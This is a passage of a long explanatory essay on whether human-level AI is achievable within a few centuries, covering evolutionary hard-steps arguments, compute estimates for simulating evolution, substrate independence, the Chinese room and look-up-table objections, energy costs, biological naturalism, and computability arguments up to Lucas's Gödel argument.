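The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools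 and seem to have some sense of number.

This makes it unlikely that the route from a worm's nervous system to a crow's depended on extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom add several qualifications:

- Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that do not scale up to human level, as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. If producing neurons of the right kind took extraordinary luck, they all benefited from it.
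- No other living species has reached human level, so the last stretch could still be very hard. It could also be fairly easy, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the role of dominant tool-user, and all the other hominids are extinct.

### The timing of the hard steps

Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. We have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to match the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared here long ago. So it is probably much longer, and intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by chance.

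Hanson showed that the timing also limits how the luck could have worked. Suppose someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the public hears about it only if they succeed. Three of the locks would take one, ten and a hundred hours on average, but in the successful attempts each seems to take about a quarter of an hour. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would seem to take about that long.

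Evolution's equivalent of such a lock is a hard step, meaning one that would take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. In the simplest model, hard steps must happen in order, and each has a constant chance of happening once the one before it is complete. If a planet does complete *n* of them in time, the chance that it finishes within the first fraction *f* of its habitable period is *fⁿ*. Earth finished with about 80% of its period gone:

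- 1 hard step: 0.8 = 80%
- 7 hard steps: 0.8⁷ = 21%
- 20 hard steps: 0.8²⁰ = about 1%
- 100 hard steps: 0.8¹⁰⁰ = about 2 in 10 billion

So there were probably only a few hard steps, and certainly not hundreds. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. But we can infer almost nothing from the model about how hard each step was, because a nearly impossible step would fit the timing as well as one that usually takes ten billion years.

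For engineers, the most important question is which steps in evolution were hard. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, they don't matter to someone who already has electricity and computer chips. If one of them was the first nervous system, or the change from an ape's brain to a human's, engineers may have to solve the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, and that the self-sampling assumption alone gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. The evidence rules out many of the ways intelligence could be extremely hard to produce, but it remains possible that evolution depended on a single very unlikely step.

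### What it would cost to rerun evolution

If intelligence was not very hard to evolve, engineers without any insight into intelligence could still produce it by simulating natural selection on a computer. The computing power this would take is an upper bound on how much human-level AI requires. It therefore also gives an upper bound on how long human-level AI will take to build if computing power keeps growing.

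Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate as part of a forecast of "transformative AI", which she defined by its impact rather than its intelligence. In Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she considers several biological comparisons. One of them is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm. An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication:

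- animals alive at any time: about 10²¹
- operations per animal: about 10⁴ a second
- operations for all of them together: 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ a second
- time since the first neurons: about 10¹⁶ seconds
- total: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Leaving out larger animals makes less difference than one might expect. By Cotra's figures, all seven billion humans together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly fewer than the worms do.

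For comparison with current AI, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The gap between 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ is fifteen powers of ten. Each power of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so closing the gap takes about 50.

Fifty doublings would take 125 years at one doubling every 2.5 years, ending around 2151, or 25 years at two doublings a year, ending around 2051. The slower rate is a little below the tenfold improvement every 6.7 years that Shulman and Bostrom reported for ordinary computers. The faster rate is close to a recent trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Fifty doublings at that rate would take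 29 years, though much of the growth comes from building larger sites, which cannot continue for long without enormous spending.

Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models may have used more. If one used ten times as much, the slower estimate would fall by about eight years.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation from the number of neurons in the world's insects and other animals. They estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of steady improvement would not be enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects artificial evolution to produce human-level AI this century. It is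 much less serious for the claim that human-level AI is achievable within a few centuries, because at the rate of improvement they used, even the 10²⁸-fold increase needed to reach the top of their range would take about 190 years.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation inside brains, while a rerun of evolution would also need a simulated world for those brains to react to. Similarly, a program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as choose moves. He does not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. A computer can run the video game Minecraft with about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, but simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be beyond any existing supercomputer.

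Simulating a fairly detailed world might not add much to the computation needed. Suppose engineers doubled Cotra's computing budget and used the extra 10²⁵ operations a second to simulate the environment. That would be enough to run four copies of Minecraft on every 10-by-10-metre plot of the Earth's surface (about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres in total). It would delay the date only by the time available computing power takes to double once. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that imitating nature closely is the best way to evolve intelligence, since engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly.

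Other critics have proposed much larger totals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects several of them, including an estimate by Ege Erdil that starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, and another for simulating the whole planet molecule by molecule. Erdil also suggests adding up to six powers of ten for the possibility that Earth was lucky. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the dates move as follows:

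| What the estimate includes | Operations | Doublings needed | Years at one doubling per 2.5 years | Years at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 50 | 125 | 25 |
| Whole Earth, from solar energy (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | 63 | 158 | 32 |
| Brains only, with the largest allowance for luck (Erdil) | 10⁴⁷ | 70 | 175 | 35 |
| Whole Earth, every molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 113 | 283 | 57 |

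Even the most extravagant estimate gives a date within three centuries if computing keeps growing exponentially for that long. But the growth would probably reach physical limits well before anyone could simulate every molecule on Earth.

The selection effect is a bigger problem for the bound than the computation needed to simulate the environment. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, engineers might have to rerun evolution about a million times, which is Erdil's six powers of ten. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, they would need thousands of extra doublings. That would take more than 8,000 years at the slower rate, and they would run out of matter for building computers long before then. So the calculation gives a useful upper bound only if Hard Intelligence is false.

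### Machines need not repeat evolution

There are also good reasons to think 10⁴¹ is far too high. Natural selection acted on many traits besides intelligence, such as immune systems, digestion and fur, and it often acted against intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom think this could lower the figure by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and see no good way to tell which. Lowering it by 10 powers of ten would leave a gap of only 5, which advances in computing would close in 8 to 42 years at the two rates above.

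Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) against using biology at all to predict when AI will arrive. Scott Alexander summarises part of the argument in his review *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky thinks training an AI falls somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds something good, and a human childhood, where an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from experience. He expects new methods to make training less like evolution and more like childhood, so that it needs much less computing power.

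These two comparisons give very different estimates of how much computation it would take to train an AI. Cotra assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. Computing power would already be sufficient if training an AI were as efficient as raising a child, but it could take more than a century to have enough if training were as wasteful as evolution. The truth is somewhere in between, and that range is too wide to predict a date.

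This is a strong objection to basing a central estimate on evolution, but Cotra did not do that. She gave the evolution comparison only 10% of the weight, and gave most of the rest to estimates for training large neural networks. Overall, she forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, while Yudkowsky expected it sooner.

The objection barely weakens the upper bound. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy explains why a biological comparison could work as a bound even if it fails as a forecast. If evolution found the best possible method, machines will match it once they have as much computing power, and sooner if it found a worse one. This assumes that engineers can find a method at least as good as evolution's, but at worst they could use the same one.

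Shulman, commenting on the same essay, also defends computing power as a basis for forecasts. He thinks it explains more of the progress in AI than the number of people working on it, because computing power has grown by many powers of ten and the workforce by only a few. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, tested the idea on chess. He found that someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern programs, or on less than a thousandth with modern hardware. That makes hardware look much more important. But software looked far more important when he asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware.

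Recent AI models support Yudkowsky's view on this point. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute alone no longer indicates what a model can do.

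## Does intelligence depend on what it is made of?

The emulation and evolutionary arguments both start from something that works in living tissue and conclude that something similar would work in a computer. That step relies on substrate independence, the thesis that a mental capacity depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

Addition is a simple example. To add 27 and 15, an old mechanical calculator turns toothed wheels, and a wheel that passes nine pushes the next one forward to carry the ten. A pocket calculator uses transistors, and a child uses neurons. All three get 42, even though brass, silicon and brain tissue have very little in common.

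### From pain to programs

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this idea to the mind in 1967. Some philosophers then believed that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, so that pain just is a particular type of activity in nerve cells. Putnam replied that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in three lines:

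1. At least some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system.
2. If a kind of mental state can do so, it is not identical to any one physical kind.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

Philosophers call the first premise multiple realisability. It helped popularise functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from damage to the body and leads to crying out, nursing the injury and wanting relief. Likewise, anything that reliably catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring, a cage or glue.

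In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. He accepted that every event in psychology or economics is a physical event, but thought that their laws could not be translated into physics, because the things they describe take too many physical forms. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit, but someone who described only the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would miss the general rule. Computers encouraged this way of thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* points out that no single physical process takes place in every machine that carries out a "copy" command.

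Multiple realisability has had many critics. David Lewis compared it to a lottery whose single winning number changes each week. Pain could likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Other philosophers note that neuroscientists routinely apply findings from one species to another, which would be odd if the same mental state took a completely different form in each.

These disputes matter much less to engineers than to philosophers. Someone who agrees with Lewis that pain is one physical state in people and another in molluscs has no obvious reason to rule out a third in silicon. The similarity between species may show only that related animals inherited the same parts.

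### Behaviour, cost and consciousness

The statement that silicon can do what a brain does could mean any of these:

- **Behaviour:** a machine made of silicon could perform every intellectual task that people can.
- **Cost:** it could do so quickly and cheaply enough to be worth building.
- **Consciousness:** it would also have experiences like a person's.

The few-centuries claim is about what machines can do, so it requires the statements about behaviour and cost but not the one about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computers of the present kind will ever be conscious, makes the same distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and says a system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Much of the writing against substrate independence is about consciousness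 alone, but is easy to mistake for an argument that machines could never be as capable as people.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument in favour of substrate independence is also about consciousness. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines someone's neurons being swapped for silicon chips. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show, namely that a silicon system organised exactly like a human brain would have no experiences:

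1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip. The chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals, works out what the neuron would have done, and sends out the same signals in return. The person behaves exactly as before.
2. The surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, without converting them into chemicals and back.
3. They continue until no neurons are left. By assumption, the final system is not conscious, though it still behaves like the original person.
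4. Somewhere along the way, then, consciousness either vanished suddenly or faded.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, wiped out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through the process might watch a basketball game, see the players' uniforms as a dull pink, and sincerely insist that they were bright red. This person would be conscious and rational, with nothing wrong in the way their brain functioned, but mistaken about almost everything they were experiencing.
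7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the original assumption is probably false.

Chalmers says this is not conclusive proof. One weakness is that the half-replaced person would say the same words whatever they were experiencing, so a sceptic who distrusts the all-silicon system's reports of its experiences has no clear reason to trust this person's reports either.

If the fading qualia argument works, it shows that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same conscious experiences. It does not show that a chip could do a neuron's job, because its first step assumes this. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the conclusion could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation. So it would be circular to use gradual replacement as evidence that silicon can match human intelligence.

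The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts the first step, which he compares with the history of artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, and decades later they still used mechanical hearts only as temporary replacements, partly because of problems with durability and power supply. Chips are also bulkier than the groups of neurons they would replace, differ from them in timing, and run on electricity instead of glucose. These are good reasons to think nobody will ever carry out the operation, but weaker reasons to doubt brain emulation, since an emulation does not have to fit inside a skull or exchange chemicals with living cells.

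### The Chinese room and the look-up table

Two famous arguments against machine intelligence also grant that a machine could behave like a person. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacks what Searle calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story does not mention whether he did.

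Searle imagines following the program himself, in Chinese, which he does not know. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

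A common reply is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply is that a program simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand Chinese. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. The system produces the right answers, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes understand them. He argues that an emulation would copy the pattern of a brain's activity without the causal powers that produce understanding.

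Searle calls the brain a machine, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. He says it is an empirical question whether other materials can produce understanding, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denies only that running a program is ever enough to produce understanding.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block objects that a machine could win Turing's imitation game by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. It continues this way for the hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes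 a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Such a machine could not exist in practice. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

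Block doesn't think material matters either. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He rules out the look-up machine because of the kind of processing it does. But he would probably rule out some brain emulations too. He thinks a computer would not be intelligent if it imitated someone by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and he suggests the same might be true of one that simulated their neurons.

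Defining intelligence by behaviour avoids both arguments without refuting them. Searle stipulates that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and Block describes a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, so neither gives a reason to think engineers could not build a machine with human abilities. If they are right, a human-level AI might write an excellent novel in Chinese without understanding it.

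### Does human thought need wet tissue?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) questions what silicon can do. He points out that general-purpose computers can all carry out the same computations only if they have unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has.

The Chinese room shows how much speed matters. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Cotra used, and the man in the room performs one. He would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to do what the brain does in a second, so the room would be too slow to be useful whether or not it understood anything.

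Kelly concludes that two very different materials can never support equivalent thinking in real time, and that very human-like thought requires very human-like wet tissue. He argues that artificial tissue of that kind would be enormously expensive, and that the closer it came to a real brain, the less reason there would be to make it, since human reproduction already produces a brain in nine months.

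Kelly is right that hardware affects which kinds of thinking are practical, but that doesn't mean human abilities require tissue. A typical neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip performs trillions of operations. The brain makes up for this with 86 billion neurons working at once. Engineers can instead use fewer, faster parts. Silicon has also produced more human-like results than Kelly expected. GPT-4.5, which passed a Turing test in 2025, runs on ordinary chips.

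Kelly could reply that the processing behind the conversation is still nothing like a person's, and he may well be right. But a machine can match people's abilities without thinking the way they do. Kelly considers this difference AI's main advantage, and compares AI to the aeroplane, which flies with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping. His argument is a reason to expect that human-like thinking will be hard to reproduce, but only a weak reason to doubt that machines can be as capable as people.

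### Twenty watts

Thagard published a more careful version of the argument from cost in 2022:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that his argument is not strictly a proof, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. His premises are clearly true in the sense he intends, which is that a change in one thing causes important changes in the other. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, and on one account our ancestors could support such a large brain only after they learned to cook. But this shows only that the material affects how quickly a system can think and how much energy it needs. Thagard has shown that some materials are much worse than others for building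 a mind, but several could still be good enough. He says himself that his argument does not rule out AI.

AI hardware does use far more power than the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip introduced in 2025, can draw 1,400 watts, as much as 70 brains, and large AI models run on many chips at once. Thagard cites an estimate from 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, 25 million times what the brain uses.

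Comparing the energy used for each task gives a different picture. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including overheads such as cooling. A person would use up the same energy in:

- 43 seconds, counting only the brain (20 watts)
- 9 seconds, counting the whole body (about 100 watts)

Few people could write a useful answer in nine seconds, so AI probably already uses less energy than a person for many short written tasks. But the median request is presumably easy, and Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model.

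Training is where brains have the clearest advantage. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the chips perform a trillion operations for each joule of energy, which is plausible for current hardware:

- brain, first twenty years: 20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3,500 kilowatt-hours
- AI model: 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28 million kilowatt-hours

The model needs about 8,000 times as much energy, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $2.8 million, a small sum for a large company. The company also has to train the model only once and can then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

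Energy is a more serious problem for brain emulation. At the same price, half a gigawatt costs $50,000 an hour. No employer would pay that to replace someone earning $25 an hour, even though it is within Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times a worker's cost, which in this case is $250,000 an hour.

But the estimate of half a gigawatt assumes conventional computers, which are badly suited to the job. Neuromorphic chips are laid out more like a brain, with many simple units that communicate mostly with their neighbours and only when there is a signal to send. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would use about 6,000 watts, which would cost 60 cents an hour. This is optimistic, because TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones and have fewer connections. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post from 2024, estimates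 that neuromorphic computers could use 10,000 times less power than ordinary processors. That would reduce half a gigawatt to 50 kilowatts, which would cost $5 an hour.

The post also explains that conventional computers waste so much energy because they keep software separate from hardware. This lets one machine run many different programs, but every layer of translation between the two uses energy. There was no evolutionary pressure to separate the two in brains. A very efficient artificial brain might therefore have to give up some of the convenience of software, such as being easy to copy.

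The success of neuromorphic chips also weakens the claim that the material is what matters. TrueNorth and Nvidia's processors are both made of silicon, but they use very different amounts of energy because their designers organised it differently.

### Life and metabolism

Seth makes the most developed recent case that minds depend on living matter. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He accepts that life need not be based on carbon. In an essay quoted in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he writes that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". One of his reasons is that some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism.

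If an emulation only has to behave like a person, this affects only how much computing power it needs. Tracking the chemicals in each part of a cell, as well as its electrical activity, delays the dates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap by 11 to 19 years. That delay hardly affects a forecast of emulation within centuries, though it matters for a forecast of decades.

Seth's deeper worry is that simulating a process may not be enough. He groups metabolism with digestion and blood circulation as functions that require particular material properties. A perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest food, and if consciousness is like digestion, a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

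Some processes, unlike digestion, still happen when they are simulated. Chalmers observes that a simulated computer is a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* makes the same point about a simulated calculator, which really adds and multiplies. Consciousness could be like the rainstorm or like the calculator, but intelligence, judged by performance, is clearly like the calculator, because a proof found by a simulated mathematician would be as valid as one found by a living one.

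Other critics doubt that life is special even for consciousness. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and surprising abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can convincingly separate the materials that could support consciousness from those that couldn't.

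Biological naturalism would weaken the case for human-level AI within a few centuries only if machines needed consciousness to reach that level. Seth raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence require consciousness, but he thinks that neither logic nor the laws of nature require the two to occur together. Even if consciousness was part of how people evolved intelligence, engineers might produce the same abilities without it.

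A few writers link intelligence to living tissue. According to *Questioning Computationalism*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that neurons compete for energy and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. The post first responds that programmers can simulate competition in software, as they have for decades with genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions to a problem by keeping the most successful ones. If simulated competition is enough, Dennett's idea is about how a brain is organised, not what it is made of.

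The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that a functionalist can reject the usual claims about multiple realisability. A functionalist could hold that a mind depends entirely on organisation, but of a kind that living things have and ordinary computers lack. This would be a problem for the few-centuries claim if some intellectual task required that kind of organisation and engineers could not build it. Thagard comes closest to naming such tasks. He thinks computers are unlikely ever to reproduce the way human bodies use energy, so AI will have to duplicate or work around what imagery, emotion and conscious experience contribute to human thought. But a machine that worked around them successfully would still count as human-level AI.

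## Is there anything the brain does that no computer can do?

Brain emulation would fail on any hardware if the brain did something no step-by-step procedure can reproduce. A task is computable if a computer could carry it out by such a procedure, given enough time and memory. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that some tasks are not computable, and a few philosophers and physicists think human thought includes one of them.

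### What a Turing machine can do

Turing described his machine in 1936, before electronic computers existed. It has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules fixes what the head writes, which way it moves, and which internal state the machine enters next. Turing modelled it on a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper, who at the time was called a "computer". He also showed that one universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

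The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, and demands no insight or ingenuity from a person who follows it on paper. Turing did not think anyone could prove such a thesis, and he described the status of a closely related one as "something between a theorem and a definition". But nobody has found a counterexample, and Church's and Turing's definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions even though they looked very different.

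Some precisely stated tasks are beyond every Turing machine. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a program, Predictor, that always got this right:

1. They could write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
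2. If Predictor's answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
3. Now they give Contrary its own text. Whatever Predictor's answer is, Contrary does the opposite.
4. So Predictor gets at least one case wrong, and no program can do what it was supposed to do.

This limit gives people no obvious advantage over machines, because people can't solve the halting problem either. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has been unsolved since 1742. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could settle it by working out whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops. To show that brains can do more than computers, a critic has to find an uncomputable task that people perform.

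### From a clerk to a brain

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can do by rote, so it doesn't settle what a brain can do. Even Searle, who denied that a program could understand Chinese, overlooked this. In a 1992 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that a digital computer can "demonstrably" simulate the brain, because Church's thesis covers anything people can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis gives no reason to think that everything in nature can be described that way.

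The physicist David Deutsch proposed the missing premise in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985): a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine could not do this in a world that obeyed classical physics, because positions and speeds would vary continuously and the machine has only discrete states. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could do it in the actual world. It would do some tasks faster than any ordinary computer, but it could compute only the functions that a Turing machine can.

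Human-level AI does not require perfect simulation. The argument that a computer could simulate the brain needs only a weaker version of the principle, which philosophers call the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired degree of accuracy.
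3. So a universal Turing machine can simulate the human brain to any desired degree of accuracy.

The mathematics in this argument is Turing's proof that one machine can run every program. The first premise comes from biology, and few people deny it except those who think part of the mind is non-physical. The second is a conjecture about physics. Deutsch insisted that his principle was empirical and compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. No single experiment could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

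So far, no physical process, in the brain or elsewhere, has been shown to do anything beyond what a computer can compute, but the question is still open. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that an ordinary wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that no Turing machine can even approximate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Other theorists have designed hypercomputers, devices that would compute what Turing machines cannot. One design sends a computer on an endless journey near a huge rotating black hole, while its owner takes a shorter path and receives the result of an infinitely long calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* concludes that nobody has shown any of the proposed hypercomputers to be buildable and reliable.

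Many of these designs depend on infinite precision. For example, a single exact length could encode the answer to every case of the halting problem in its decimal places, but reading them all would require a perfect measurement. A brain could hardly work this way, because its cells are noisy. Anything it does reliably has to survive small errors, so a simulation whose errors are smaller than the noise should do just as well. This is a good reason to accept the second premise for brains, even if it is false for some exotic system.

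True randomness would not give brains an advantage either. If atoms decay at random, a Geiger counter can produce a sequence of clicks that no Turing machine would ever print. But a random sequence doesn't solve any problem, and an engineer who needed one could plug a Geiger counter into the computer.

### Why "in principle" sets no date

The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis allows the computer unlimited time and memory. A task can be computable and still be intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow too fast for anyone to meet them in practice. Simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer is a good example. A complete description of *n* particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2ⁿ numbers:

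- 10 particles: about 1,000 numbers
- 50 particles: about 10¹⁵ numbers
- 300 particles: about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, estimate that a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and object that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate them. If emulation required this much detail, it would be possible in principle but would never happen.

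So the argument from physics removes an objection to human-level AI but gives no reason to expect it within a few centuries. The timeline still depends on whether a much coarser simulation of the brain is good enough.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The most famous attempt to find something that people can do and computers can't starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving other statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic has some arithmetical truth that can't be proved within it.

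Gödel translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers, which let him construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in the system". If the sentence had a proof, the system could also prove that the proof exists. That would contradict the sentence, so the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, the sentence cannot be proved in it and is therefore true.

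Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961):

1. A machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and a definite set of operations. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, and the arithmetical truths the machine can produce are the ones that can be derived in that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
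3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An obvious response is to add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that this creates a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because that instruction is another definite rule, and the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence it can't prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine and he then finds its weak point.

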